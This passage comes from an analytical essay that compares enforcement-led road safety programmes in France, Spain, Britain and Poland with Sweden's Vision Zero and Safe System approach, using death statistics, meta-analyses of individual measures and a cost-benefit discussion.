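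It is surprising that the estimated number of lives saved is larger for the speech than for the cameras. Drivers may have slowed down because they expected more enforcement, and heavy media coverage probably helped. But the estimate for the speech also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the second half of 2002. The camera estimate may similarly include the effect of heavier penalties for drink-driving, which began only four months before the cameras. The model could not separate the two, so Blais and Carnis kept whichever variable predicted deaths better. They also had no comparison country.

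Speed measurements make a large effect more believable. The average speed of French cars fell from 89.5 km/h in 2002 to 79.3 km/h in 2012. Under the power model with an exponent of 5.5, a fall of that size on a single road would cut deaths by 49%. This is only a rough check because France's average covers many kinds of road, but it shows that slower driving could account for most of the improvement.

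The first cameras photographed only the front of a vehicle, where motorcycles have no number plate. After the cameras arrived, the death rate fell by 21% for motorcyclists and 49% for people in cars. This difference is consistent with the threat of a fine having an effect, though people in cars also benefited from airbags and stronger car bodies.

The gains became harder to extend. Blais and Carnis noted that adding cameras maintained the effect on deaths but did not increase it proportionally, and that the effect on injury crashes faded. *L'impact local des radars fixes* (Roux and Zamora, 2013), which followed the working paper *Short and Medium-Run Local Effects of Fixed Speed Enforcement Cameras on Accidents*, also describes a large local effect after installation and a smaller one in the long run. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, called the cameras' results indisputable,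 but according to a Sénat report they seemed to be reaching their limits.

### The 80 km/h limit

France's next big measure came on 1 July 2018, when undivided two-way roads that had a 90 km/h limit went down to 80 (Cerema, *Lowering the speed limit to 80 km/h*, 2019). Mean speed fell by 3.5 km/h, slightly more than after the same change in Norway. Carnis (2022) compared these roads with a control network and estimated that the lower limit saved 331 to 389 lives in 18 months.

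That is roughly 220 to 260 lives a year. National deaths fell by 204 between 2017 and 2019, so the new limit could account for the entire fall. It could have saved more lives if more drivers had obeyed it, as 58% were still exceeding it in December 2019.

Progress then stopped. France had 3,244 deaths in 2019 and 3,263 in 2025. More traffic does not explain this, since ITF's *Road Safety Annual Report 2024* (2024) shows 3.6% less traffic in 2023 than in 2017–2019. In 2025 France created an offence of vehicular homicide for fatal crashes caused by deliberately reckless driving, but kept the main penalties the same.

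### Spain's penalty points

Spanish road deaths peaked at 9,344 in 1989, according to *Different ways… same message?*, a history of the country's road safety campaigns. By 2015 they had fallen by 82%, to 1,689. In July 2006 Spain introduced a penalty points system, under which drivers lose points for offences and eventually their licence. In December 2007 it made extreme speeding a crime and toughened the criminal law on other dangerous driving.

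Road deaths in Spain fell by 40%, from about 4,100 in 2006 to about 2,500 in 2010. The timing of the fall is weak evidence that penalties caused it. Deaths in Sweden fell by the same percentage between 2006–2008 and 2010. The financial crisis hit both countries, and Spain's recession was especially deep. Spain was also building motorways and replacing old cars.

The best evaluation covers only Barcelona. *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions*, a review of studies in the city, reports that in the first 11 months of the points system, injury collisions fell by 6%, and by 8% on the ring road. Injuries fell by 9% among men, with no significant effect among women or people over 50. The larger effects on a fast road and among men suggest that the points deterred some risky driving. But the study ended before the criminal penalties began, and the result may not apply to rural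 roads, where speeds are higher.

Barcelona's enforcement of a 1992 helmet law had a larger effect, but on a smaller group, motorcyclists. Police stopped riders without helmets, fined them and held their vehicles until they put one on. Three years later, motorcycle deaths were 25% lower than expected without the law.

Spain had 1,777 road deaths in 2025, slightly more than in 2015, and its mortality rate was unchanged at 36 per million people.

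### Britain's low rate and long plateau

Britain is the strongest evidence that a country can have very safe roads without adopting Vision Zero nationally. The United Kingdom had no national zero target for most of the period since 1997, yet it had 28 road deaths per million inhabitants in 2015, compared with 27 in Sweden.

British police began using speed cameras in 1992. A national programme run by partnerships of police, highway authorities and courts accelerated their installation between 2001 and 2005 (Allsop, 2010). Deaths in Great Britain fell from about 3,400 in 2000 to 1,850 in 2010, an average of 5.9% a year. Sweden's fell by an average of 7.7% a year over the same decade, though its decision to stop counting suicides as road deaths slightly increased that figure.

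Cameras explain only part of the fall in British road deaths. Another 1,000 cameras might prevent about 190 deaths a year, but the benefit is concentrated near each camera. Cameras were also one part of a broader strategy for 2000 to 2010, and Britain had long used roundabouts and traffic calming. Bonander considered Britain's policies similar to Sweden's.

The improvement then stalled, with 1,804 deaths in the United Kingdom in 2015 and 1,808 in 2019. Deaths dropped during the pandemic, rose again to 1,766 in 2022 and fell to a provisional 1,612 in 2025. The United Kingdom now has 23 deaths per million people, compared with 19 in Sweden. Britain went more than a decade without a new road safety strategy, which may have contributed to the plateau, but Sweden's progress also slowed after 2010 despite its targets and indicators.

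In 2026 Britain finally published a strategy that commits it to 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured by 2035. Like Sweden's interim targets, this target has a deadline, but it requires a much steeper reduction. To meet it from the 2025 level, deaths and serious injuries combined would have to fall by about 10% a year. They fell by only 0.7% a year from 2015 to 2025, although changes in how the police record injuries make that figure approximate.

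### Poland's slow start

Poland adopted Vision Zero in 2005 as part of its national programme GAMBIT 2005. The programme aimed to cut road deaths by more than half, to at most 2,800 in 2013, with an interim target of 3,500 in 2010. Poland missed the interim target, with 3,907 deaths in 2010, although this was 31% fewer than in 2003. It also missed the final target, and still had 2,938 deaths in 2015.

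Jamroz, Michalski and Żukowska (2017), in *Polish Experience of Implementing Vision Zero*, blame weak management for much of the shortfall. The government carried out only 84 of the 144 planned tasks. It never named a leader for the programme or set up an efficient system to fund and monitor it.

Jamroz and colleagues report that the programme saved about 6,000 lives in seven years. That seems too high. Deaths hardly fell until 2008, and even in 2010 they were only about 1,750 below the 2003 level. Two full years at the 2010 level would mean 3,500 fewer deaths, so the researchers must have assumed that deaths would otherwise have risen. Some rise is plausible because traffic was growing quickly, but it is implausible that the programme accounts for the whole difference between projected and actual deaths.

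### Why Polish deaths fell after 2019

Road deaths in Poland fell by 43% between 2019 and 2025, from 2,909 to 1,660, compared with a 10% fall in the rest of the EU. The decline came in steps, with no progress from 2022 to 2024.

| | Road deaths in Poland | Change in Poland | Change in the rest of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,909 | | |
| 2020 | 2,491 | −14% | −18% |
| 2021 | 2,245 | −10% | +8% |
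| 2022 | 1,896 | −16% | +6% |
| 2023 | 1,893 | 0% | −1% |
| 2024 | 1,896 | 0% | −3% |
| 2025 | 1,660 | −12% | −1% |

The pandemic explains the first drop, which was no larger than elsewhere. In 2021 Poland gave priority to pedestrians approaching a crossing, whereas drivers previously had to yield only to people who had already stepped onto it, according to Notes from Poland, an English-language news site. The same reform set a minimum distance between vehicles and a uniform urban speed limit, according to the European Commission's *Enhancing road safety*. The urban limit had been higher at night.

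Poland raised its traffic fines sharply in 2022. Drivers who exceed the limit by 30 km/h or more now pay at least 1,500 złoty, and at least 3,000 if they do it again within two years. The maximum fine a court can impose rose from 5,000 to 30,000 złoty. Insurers also gained access to drivers' records and can charge repeat offenders more.

Tutka, Kunikowski and Łopata (2025), in *An analysis of the influence of legal changes*, estimated the effect on road deaths in Poland with an interrupted time series for 2015 to 2022 that allowed for the pandemic. Deaths fell by 22.4% of the 2019 level, or about 650 in 2022. The same model showed no significant fall in Czechia or Germany.

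The estimate of 650 is nearly twice the recorded fall of 349 from 2021 to 2022. It implies that deaths would have risen to about 2,550 without the new law. Some rise was likely, since deaths rose in most of Europe as traffic recovered. If deaths in Poland had risen by 6%, as they did in the rest of the EU, there would have been about 2,380. By that simpler comparison, Poland had about 490 fewer deaths than expected, a reduction of 20%.

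The exact start date of the fines is unclear. Tutka and colleagues date most of them to September 2022, while Notes from Poland (2023) reported large increases at the start of that year. The earlier date fits the fall in deaths better. Crashes began to decline in December 2021, just before the law took effect, which suggests that some drivers changed their behaviour in anticipation, as they may have done in France.

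Fines cannot explain the improvement in 2021. Polish deaths fell by 10% that year. If they had risen by 8%, as they did in the rest of the EU, Poland would have recorded about 450 more deaths. Pedestrian priority probably helped, but it applied for only part of the year, and Tutka and colleagues did not test it separately. Deaths had also fallen less in Poland than in other countries in 2020, so they should have rebounded less. The first full year of pedestrian priority was 2022, so some of the effect credited to fines may be due to that rule.

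New roads are a less likely cause of the sudden falls. Jamroz and colleagues count the building of motorways and expressways among Poland's most effective measures, and moving traffic to roads that separate opposing traffic should save lives. But a motorway network grows over many years, so it would produce a gradual decline. The steady trend in Tutka and colleagues' model is only about 24 fewer deaths a year. New roads may have saved more lives than that, with traffic growth hiding the benefit, but they do not explain the abrupt fall in 2022.

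The cause of the 2025 fall is unknown. The fall came three years after the higher fines, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. One year is too short to tell whether Poland has started another period of progress.

### Rates of decline compared

The table below uses ETSC figures for the same ten years in each country. The yearly change is the constant rate that would turn the 2015 total into the 2025 total.

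| | Deaths per million, 2015 | Deaths, 2015 | Deaths, 2025 | Average yearly change in deaths | Deaths per million, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 77 | 2,938 | 1,660 | −5.5% | 45 |
| France | 54 | 3,461 | 3,263 | −0.6% | 49 |
| Spain | 36 | 1,689 | 1,777 | +0.5% | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 28 | 1,804 | 1,612 | −1.1% | 23 |
| Sweden | 27 | 259 | 203 | −2.4% | 19 |

The order is the same with three-year averages at the start and end of the period, which reduce the effect of unusual years. Sweden did better than France, Spain and the United Kingdom despite starting with the lowest rate. This is modest evidence in favour of the Swedish approach.

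But these ten years are a poor test of enforcement in France, Spain and Britain, whose main programmes began before 2010. Over longer periods, deaths did not clearly fall faster in Sweden. French deaths per million fell by about 6.5% a year from 2001 to 2015, compared with about 6% in Sweden from 2000 to 2015. Spanish deaths fell by 6.4% a year from their 1989 peak to 2015, compared with 4.3% in Sweden from 1990 to 2015. Measuring from a peak makes Spain's decline look faster, and Sweden did better than Britain in the 2000s. Still, these figures give little support to the claim that system design cuts national deaths faster than enforcement.

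### Why a dangerous country can improve faster

France and Spain also had more room to improve than Sweden. Suppose one country has 100 road deaths per million inhabitants, 60 of which would not happen if drivers obeyed the speed and alcohol limits. Another has 25 deaths per million, 5 of them avoidable in this way. Equally effective enforcement that halved the avoidable deaths in both countries would cut total deaths by 30% in the first and 10% in the second.

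A country with dangerous roads can also copy measures that others have tested. Its cars tend to be older, so replacing them improves safety more.

The pattern across Europe fits this explanation. In the six countries in ETSC's data with more than 80 deaths per million in 2015, deaths fell by an average of 32% over the next decade, compared with 16% in the five safest countries, excluding tiny Malta. A fair comparison would therefore match countries with similar starting rates. Britain is the closest match for Sweden here, and Sweden has done somewhat better since 2015.

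A high starting rate makes fast progress possible but does not guarantee it. Poland had 77 road deaths per million people in 2015 and made almost no progress in the next four years. France's rate was twice Sweden's in 2015 and has fallen much more slowly since.

### Where the label breaks down

Roads and cars also changed in these four countries, so calling them enforcement-led can be misleading. The French government was reviewing dangerous stretches of road and unsuitable speed limits while it installed cameras, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale. In that reply, to a question from the deputy Yvan Lachaud, the government argued that changes in behaviour explain most short-term movements in deaths, while roads and vehicles matter more over the medium term. This is a sensible reading of the French record, since a new camera can change how people drive within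 weeks but old cars take many years to be replaced.

Poland also combined road improvements with stricter rules. The Polish government's *Government allocates huge resources to road safety* lists new pavements, crossings and speed bumps alongside the rule changes. When Poland won ETSC's annual award in 2023, the council's director credited a combination of targets, infrastructure and enforcement, according to the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *ETSC awards its 2023 Road Safety Performance Index Award* (2023).

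Some measures also belong to both categories. France's 80 km/h limit follows the Swedish principle that a road without a barrier needs a lower speed, but it works only if drivers obey it. Helmets, like forgiving roads, protect riders in a crash, but it took police checks to get riders in Barcelona to wear them.

Sweden is known for road design, but it also had far more speed cameras per person than France. It had about 2,200 in 2020 for 10 million people, while France had about 4,100 in 2013 for more than six times as many people. French cameras may well have fined more drivers, since fines are not the main aim of the Swedish ones. Even so, comparing the two countries does not separate the effects of design from those of enforcement.

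## How design, enforcement and education compare

Evaluations of single measures can separate the effects of design and enforcement better than national records can, because they compare roads, cars or drivers with the measure to those without it. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such evaluations, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

### Measure by measure

The effects below apply only to the roads, drivers or crashes each measure reaches. The times are rough judgements based partly on the national programmes.

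| Measure | Estimated effect | Time to introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Median barriers | 45% to 70% fewer deaths and serious injuries between junctions | Years for one road, decades for a network |
| Roundabouts | 65% fewer fatal crashes, 40% fewer injury crashes | Years |
| 30 km/h zones with physical measures | 15% to 40% fewer injuries | Months for a street, a decade for a country |
| Speed cameras | 11% to 44% fewer fatal and serious crashes near the camera | Months to a few years |
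| Roadside breath testing | At least 17% fewer alcohol-related crashes | Weeks |
| Publicity campaigns | 9% fewer crashes | Weeks |
| Driver education in schools | No reduction found | A school year |
| Courses for licensed drivers | 2% fewer crashes, possibly none | Months |
| Electronic stability control | About half of single-vehicle crashes | 15 to 20 years, as cars are replaced |
| Automatic emergency braking | 38% to 50% fewer rear-end crashes | 15 to 20 years, as cars are replaced |

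A measure that prevents a large share of one type of road death may save few lives overall if that type is uncommon. Junctions account for about 10% of Swedish road deaths, so replacing every junction with a roundabout would reduce total deaths by only 6% or 7%. Similarly, if a quarter of a country's road deaths involve alcohol, breath testing that cuts those deaths by 17% lowers the total by about 4%.

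### Barriers, roundabouts and slow zones

In a Swedish case study by iRAP, a charity that rates the safety of roads, deaths and serious injuries on country roads with median barriers and a 90 km/h limit fell by more than 70% between junctions, and by more than 60% with junctions included. On roads with a 110 km/h limit, where injury crashes were more frequent, they fell by only about 45% between junctions. Barriers tend to increase the total number of crashes, because drivers who would have drifted across an empty lane unharmed now hit a cable, but the crashes are much less severe.

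Road authorities choose where to put barriers, so regression to the mean may inflate these figures somewhat. It is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because head-on crashes cause many of the deaths on these roads and cable barriers physically prevent most of those crashes.

Cost and road width slow the rollout of median barriers more than doubts about their benefit do. Frith (2020), in *A compendium providing a summary of the current knowledge*, reviewed barriers on narrow roads for New Zealand's transport agency. Design guides there recommend about 2.5 metres between opposing lanes, but Sweden has fitted cable barriers in one-metre gaps on roads 9 or 10 metres wide, without widening the roads. These roads have less than half the rate of deaths and serious injuries of Sweden's remaining two-lane roads, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Frith found no recorded crash in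 which a vehicle pushed a narrow barrier into oncoming traffic. The average repair after a strike cost NZ$2,700, while New Zealand valued preventing one death at NZ$4.53 million, enough for almost 1,700 repairs.

The evidence on roundabouts is more extensive. *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (Elvik, 2017) pooled 154 estimates from 44 studies and found only weak signs of publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. The effect on crashes that damaged only property was unclear, as expected of a forgiving design. The CMF Clearinghouse, an American database of safety measures, lists a slightly larger reduction in fatal crashes, 72%, from the same study in its entry *Convert intersection to roundabout*. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 90%.

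Estimates for 30 km/h zones differ more. Grundy and colleagues (2009) studied London's 20 mph zones, most of which had humps or similar measures, and found 42% fewer casualties after allowing for the general decline. A Cochrane review by Bunn and colleagues pooled controlled studies of traffic calming across whole neighbourhoods and found 15% fewer injuries. It also estimated 21% fewer deaths, but the interval ran from a 77% fall to more than a doubling because each study recorded few deaths. Signs alone have much less effect, lowering typical speeds in England by only about 1 mph.

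### Cameras and breath tests

In a Cochrane review of speed cameras by Wilson and colleagues (2010), all 28 studies that measured crashes found fewer near the cameras, but the studies varied so much in method and quality that the reviewers gave a range instead of an average. *The Safe System Approach and technology* (Booker, Dolce and Obi, 2024) cites results within or close to that range. Fixed cameras in Sweden cut deaths by 30%, and mobile cameras in the Netherlands cut injury crashes by 21%. On the Dutch roads, the share of drivers speeding fell from 27.4% to 15.6%. Red-light cameras in American cities had a smaller effect, reducing all fatal crashes at junctions with signals by 14%.

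Erke, Goldenbeld and Vaa (2009) pooled 40 studies of drink-driving checkpoints. The 17% in the table is their cautious estimate after correcting for publication bias. Results were better in Australia, where police tested drivers on a much larger scale. More recently, Lithuanian police adopted contactless alcohol detectors, checked more than 58,300 drivers in one week and had new criminal penalties to enforce. Drink-driving deaths there fell from 20 in 2020 to 10 in 2024, according to ETSC. Such small numbers are uncertain, and ten fewer deaths is a modest part of the country's total fall of 104 road deaths between 2015 and 2025.

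### Campaigns and driver education

Publicity seems to work better than its reputation suggests. Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa (2011) pooled 119 results from 67 studies and estimated a 9% fall in crashes, with an interval of 6% to 12%. However, many of the campaigns ran alongside extra policing, and a poster that warns of breath tests works partly because police carry out the tests. The figure is therefore best read as the effect of campaigns as governments usually run them, and publicity alone probably achieves less.

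Driver education has the weakest record of the three approaches, and some of the most rigorous studies have tested it. Ker and colleagues reviewed 24 randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers, mostly people with past offences. Crashes fell by 2%, with a confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 1% rise. In a Cochrane review of driver education in schools, Roberts and Kwan found no evidence of fewer crashes across three trials with nearly 18,000 students. The courses led some teenagers to get their licences earlier, which increased their exposure to risk.

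Education programmes often appear successful because their evaluators ask participants what they thought. In Ireland, 464 teachers have trained to deliver Road Safety Matters, a course for 15- and 16-year-olds. Teachers and students gave overwhelmingly positive feedback, reporting practical learning and better attitudes, but this feedback doesn't show whether the students will crash less.

### Safety technology in cars

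Researchers usually estimate the effect of stability control by comparing types of crash, because careful people may buy safer cars, which would distort a direct comparison of cars with and without it. Suppose that cars with stability control had 60 skidding crashes and were hit from behind 100 times, while cars without it had 120 skidding crashes and were also hit from behind 100 times. Stability control does not stop other drivers from hitting a car from behind, so those crashes indicate how much each group was exposed to traffic. Relative to that exposure, cars with stability control had half as many skidding crashes.

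Erke (2008) pooled studies of this kind and found a 49% fall in single-vehicle crashes, but warned that publication bias had probably exaggerated it.

Automatic braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes. Fildes and colleagues (2015) combined data from several countries and found 38% fewer rear-end crashes, with a confidence interval of 18% to 53%. Booker and colleagues cite 50%. Rear-end crashes cause many injuries but relatively few deaths, so newer systems that also recognise pedestrians may save more lives, though they have a shorter record.

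Both technologies work without a decision by the driver or enforcement by police, but they spread slowly. The EU has required automatic braking in all new cars since 2024, and most cars on European roads are older than that.

### The 2018 comparison of 53 countries

The results of single measures do not show whether a whole strategy works. The best-known attempt to test whole strategies across countries is *Sustainable & Safe*, published in 2018 by the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation that also advises cities on road safety. WRI plotted the road death rates of 53 countries in 2015 against the change in their road deaths since 1994. It concluded that countries with a Safe System had both the lowest death rates and the fastest falls in deaths.

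The chart does not support that conclusion because the group it highlights, labelled "top performing countries for road safety", is defined by results. Countries selected for having few deaths and large declines in deaths will show both, whatever their policies were. A fair test would list the adopting countries and their adoption dates before examining the deaths.

WRI's own list of adopters would make such a test harder to pass, because it includes Australia and New Zealand, whose results were poor. WRI also counted Spain as a success for the Safe System, with a fall of more than 60%, although the Spanish government relied heavily on penalty points and criminal law. Measuring from 1994 also counts any fall before adoption in the policy's favour. New Zealand, for example, adopted the approach only in 2010.

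Governments also choose whether to adopt a Safe System. A country with a capable road agency and voters who care about safety is more likely to announce one, but it would be more likely to cut deaths even without one. Economic growth pays for safer cars and better hospitals in rich countries, but puts more vehicles on bad roads in poor ones. Most early adopters were rich, so comparing them with other countries partly measures the effect of wealth.

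WRI's own figures also weaken its case, because Sweden's pace was not unusual for a rich country. Sweden's road death rate fell by 55% between 1994 and 2015, an average of 3.7% a year. Across 32 mostly rich countries in an international database, road deaths fell by 42% between 2000 and 2013, or 4.1% a year. The periods differ, however, and the shorter one contains a larger share of recession years.

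WRI's evidence from American states has similar weaknesses. Minnesota adopted its Towards Zero Deaths programme in 2003, when it had 663 road deaths and the number was rising. Deaths fell by 40.5% over the next ten years, compared with roughly a quarter nationally, but some of Minnesota's fall was probably a return to normal after a bad year.

### European figures for 2025

ETSC's June 2026 report has the most recent comparison of 30 European countries. The last column shows deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, averaged over the latest three years available. The EU figure in that column covers 20 countries.

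| | Deaths per million, 2015 | Deaths per million, 2025 | Change in deaths, 2015–2025 | Deaths per billion vehicle-km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 23 | 19 | −9% | 2.2 |
| Sweden | 27 | 19 | −22% | 2.6 |
| Denmark | 31 | 23 | −24% | 2.8 |
| United Kingdom | 28 | 23 | −11% | 2.9 (Great Britain) |
| Switzerland | 31 | 24 | −15% | 3.6 |
| Estonia | 51 | 31 | −36% | 4.6 |
| Ireland | 35 | 34 | +13% | 3.4 |
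| Germany | 43 | 34 | −19% | 3.9 |
| Finland | 49 | 34 | −29% | 3.9 |
| Spain | 36 | 36 | +5% | 4.4 |
| Malta | 25 | 37 | +91% | – |
| Belgium | 68 | 37 | −42% | – |
| Slovakia | 51 | 42 | −17% | 3.0 |
| Netherlands | 37 | 42 | +22% | 5.0 |
| Slovenia | 58 | 43 | −23% | 3.7 |
| Czechia | 70 | 44 | −35% | 8.4 |
| Austria | 56 | 44 | −16% | 4.3 |
| Poland | 77 | 45 | −43% | 8.8 |
| Cyprus | 66 | 46 | −21% | – |
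| Hungary | 66 | 48 | −30% | 10.2 |
| Lithuania | 83 | 48 | −43% | 10.0 |
| France | 54 | 49 | −6% | 5.3 |
| Italy | 57 | 49 | −15% | 6.7 |
| Greece | 73 | 50 | −35% | – |
| Portugal | 57 | 55 | −1% | 7.6 |
| Latvia | 95 | 63 | −37% | 9.5 |
| Croatia | 83 | 67 | −25% | 8.6 |
| Romania | 95 | 68 | −32% | – |
| Bulgaria | 101 | 71 | −36% | – |
| Serbia | 84 | 74 | −19% | – |
| EU | 55 | 43 | −20% | 5.4 |

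The three countries that pioneered the Safe System are no longer reducing road deaths the fastest. Combined deaths in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands rose by 7% over the decade, from 996 to 1,068, while deaths in the EU fell by 20%. Combined deaths in Norway and Sweden fell by 18%, about the European average. Both countries still have the lowest death rates, but they were already among the safest in Europe before 1997.

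Hungary and France have almost the same number of deaths per inhabitant, but Hungary has nearly twice as many per kilometre driven. Countries estimate distance in different ways, so small differences in the last column mean little.

### Global figures and poorer countries

WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts the number of people killed on the world's roads in 2025 at 1.16 million. The 21% is the fall in the death rate per person since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*. Researchers in the United States estimated a higher 1.34 million deaths in 2023, Health Policy Watch reports. Two years of progress could not explain so large a gap, so most of it must come from differences in how the two groups estimate unrecorded deaths.

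Road deaths fell by 36% in WHO's European region and rose by 17% in its African region, apparently over the decade to 2021. Booker and colleagues credit the Safe System with Europe's fall because Europe has the most adopters. This inference has the same flaw as WRI's, since Europe is also much richer and its wealth could explain the fall. AP (2026) reported that poorer countries had seen little of the global improvement.

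A 2025 study by Nævestad and colleagues compared road safety management in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands with that in Ghana, Tanzania and Zambia. The researchers read policy documents and held focus groups with 73 road safety experts. They found that the three European countries mostly followed the Safe System approach. The African countries also had plans but carried out less of them, because they had poor crash data and little money, and their road safety agencies had little influence.

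In their follow-up, *Safe System maturity and Safe System readiness*, Nævestad, Sam and colleagues (2026) report a death rate 8.4 times higher in the three African countries. They distinguish what a country has implemented from the conditions that let it do so. Experts in Africa named corruption and weak institutions among the obstacles. European experts said they knew what would work, but that politicians lacked urgency and many people valued the freedom to take risks.

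This is useful evidence on why plans stall, but it cannot show how many deaths the Safe System prevents. The researchers chose three of the safest countries and three much more dangerous ones, and compared their management rather than the effects of their policies. Ghana is an example of why countries should not be judged by their plans. Its road death rate rose by 48.5% between 2010 and 2023, according to Health Policy Watch.

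### Risk compensation

An old objection to forgiving design is that people who feel safer take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American rules for safer cars had saved no lives overall, because drivers responded by taking more risks and killed more pedestrians. A later trial with Munich taxis gave the idea some support. Drivers of taxis with anti-lock brakes braked harder than drivers of taxis without them, and had about as many crashes.

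But the effect is usually partial. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws, and found that belts saved wearers' lives without a detectable increase in deaths among other people. Compensation also requires drivers to notice the protection. They can feel anti-lock brakes working, but few think about their side airbags.

Under the power model, if a median barrier cuts deaths by 60% on a road with a mean speed of 90 km/h, the mean speed would have to rise to 106 km/h to cancel the benefit, which is implausible. But a measure that cuts deaths by 5% would lose its whole benefit if drivers sped up by less than 1 km/h. Risk compensation is therefore a serious objection to minor improvements that make a road feel safer, such as smoother curves, but a weak objection to barriers.

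Governments can also compensate for safer roads by raising speed limits. When Sweden adds a barrier, it often raises the limit from 90 to 100 km/h. If mean speed rose by 5 km/h as a result, a 60% cut in deaths would shrink to 46%. This gives up some safety for shorter travel times, which may be reasonable.

### Clear roadsides in towns

American highway engineers developed their own version of forgiving design in the 1960s. They cleared trees, poles and other rigid objects from a strip beside the road, so that a driver who ran off it could recover. This worked well on rural motorways, and engineers then applied similar standards to city streets.

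In 2005, Eric Dumbaugh, an American planning researcher, challenged the view that wide, clear roadsides are safer. He compared streets in Florida and found that those with trees and buildings close to the kerb had fewer crashes, including crashes into roadside objects, than comparable streets with wide, open edges. He argued that people drive fast on a wide, clear street because it looks like a fast road. He later found that many collisions with trees and poles happened when drivers turned too quickly into a side street or driveway, rather than when they drifted off a straight road.

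His evidence comes from a small number of streets. Streets with trees and shopfronts also tend to have more pedestrians and slower traffic for other reasons, so the trees may explain only part of the effect. The mechanism is still plausible, because a small increase in speed would undo the benefit of clearing roadside objects. Suppose that 15% of deaths on a city's streets involve roadside objects, and clearing them halves those deaths. Total deaths would fall by 7.5%, but under the power model, an increase in mean speed from 50 to 50.7 km/h would cancel the gain.

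Supporters of the Safe System reply that it limits speed first. Tingvall and Haworth set a limit of 30 km/h wherever cars and pedestrians mix, however clear the roadside is. ETSC still recommends 30 km/h on urban roads and 70 km/h on undivided rural roads. On this view, a wide street where people drive past a crossing at 60 km/h does not count as a Safe System street.

The reply is right about the theory, and Dutch practice follows it by narrowing the street when the limit falls. But removing trees is easier than slowing traffic. WRI itself complains that engineers in the United States and Latin America often apply highway guidelines to city streets, which encourages dangerous speeds. Dumbaugh's finding is best read as a warning about forgiving design without speed control, which many American city streets have.

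### Which approach acts sooner and which lasts

Enforcement acts sooner, as the falls in road deaths in France and Victoria suggest, while a barrier programme takes years to affect national totals. Suppose, for illustration, a country has 1,000 road deaths a year. Enforcement prevents 150 of them each year it continues. Rebuilding roads prevents 20 in the first year, 40 in the second and so on, up to 300 a year from the fifteenth year.

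| Total deaths prevented after | Enforcement kept up | Enforcement dropped after five years | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 150 | 150 | 20 |
| 5 years | 750 | 750 | 300 |
| 10 years | 1,500 | 750 | 1,100 |
| 15 years | 2,250 | 750 | 2,400 |
| 20 years | 3,000 | 750 | 3,900 |

Rebuilding roads takes 14 years to catch up with sustained enforcement, but nine years if enforcement lapses after five. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rates. Enforcement would achieve more than assumed here in a country with many drunk drivers, and less in one that had already curbed drunk driving.

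The effects of design last longer than those of enforcement, which works only while it continues. Booker and colleagues describe a Malaysian trial of a device that warned drivers when they exceeded the limit. Average and maximum speeds fell while the device was in the car, but the effect did not last after it was removed. Seat belt laws are a partial exception, since wearing a belt became a habit for most people.

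Cameras and vehicle technology are harder to classify. Cameras are a form of enforcement, but they keep working with little police time, and the main risk is that a government will switch them off. Stability control spreads as slowly as barriers do, but it eventually protects drivers on every road, including roads that will never be rebuilt.

Most countries that cut deaths quickly used both road design and enforcement, because each prevents deaths that the other does not. A barrier saves a sober driver who falls asleep, and a breath test would not have caught that driver. On a country road with too little traffic to justify a barrier, police checks may be the only protection against a drunk driver for decades.

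## Whether a target of zero makes sense

Economists have objected to Vision Zero since Sweden adopted it. They argue that a country that keeps paying to prevent its last few road deaths will have less money for cheaper ways of saving lives. Defenders reply that planners can treat zero as a direction to work toward and still consider cost. The two sides disagree more about when a country should stop adding safety measures than about which ones it should adopt next.

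### Putting a value on a death prevented

To compare a median barrier with a faster road, an economist has to express deaths and travel time in the same unit, normally money. The usual measure for deaths is the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one fewer death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay 129 kronor to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay 12.9 million kronor, the value Sweden used in the 1990s. This does not put a price on any particular person, since nobody knows who would have died.

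A measure passes a cost-benefit test if its benefits exceed its costs. Elvik (2014), in *Problems in determining the optimal use of road safety measures*, cites an estimate for compulsory bicycle helmets in Norway. The benefit was 550 kroner per child and 735 per adult, while the cost was 500 per child and 1,000 per adult, so a helmet law would pass the test for children but not for adults.

A measure can also be used too widely even if its total benefits exceed its total costs. Elvik defines the best use of a measure as the point where a little more of it would bring as much benefit as it costs. For example, fitting all Norwegian cars with systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit would clearly bring more benefit than it costs, but fitting them to cars aged 17 or 18 years would not, because people drive old cars less.

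### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a country has €300 million to spend and values preventing a death at €4 million. Each measure below costs €100 million.

| Measure | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers on the busiest rural roads | 50 | €2 million | 2.0 |
| Slower traffic at pedestrian crossings | 40 | €2.5 million | 1.6 |
| More breath tests | 30 | €3.3 million | 1.2 |
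| Barriers on moderately busy roads | 20 | €5 million | 0.8 |
| Barriers on the quietest roads | 5 | €20 million | 0.2 |

The government prevents 120 deaths if it chooses the three measures with the highest ratios, compared with 75 if it spends everything on barriers until head-on deaths disappear.

The value the government puts on a life determines how far down the list it goes, but not the order of the measures. At €4 million per death, it would stop after three measures even if it had more money, and 25 preventable head-on deaths would still occur every year. At any value above €20 million, it would carry out all five.

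Supporters of a zero target object mainly to the limit economists would place on safety measures. In 1997, Tingvall accepted ranking measures by cost-effectiveness but not that limit, writing that society must always take an opportunity to save lives unless a more cost-effective action would bring the same safety benefit.

Vision Zero covers every kind of serious crash, so it does not require a government to eliminate head-on deaths first. But road crashes are only one cause of death. A government that spends €20 million to prevent one road death, when its hospitals could save someone for much less, makes the same mistake on a larger scale as one that insists on eliminating head-on deaths before other road deaths.

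### Whether the pursuit of zero could cost lives

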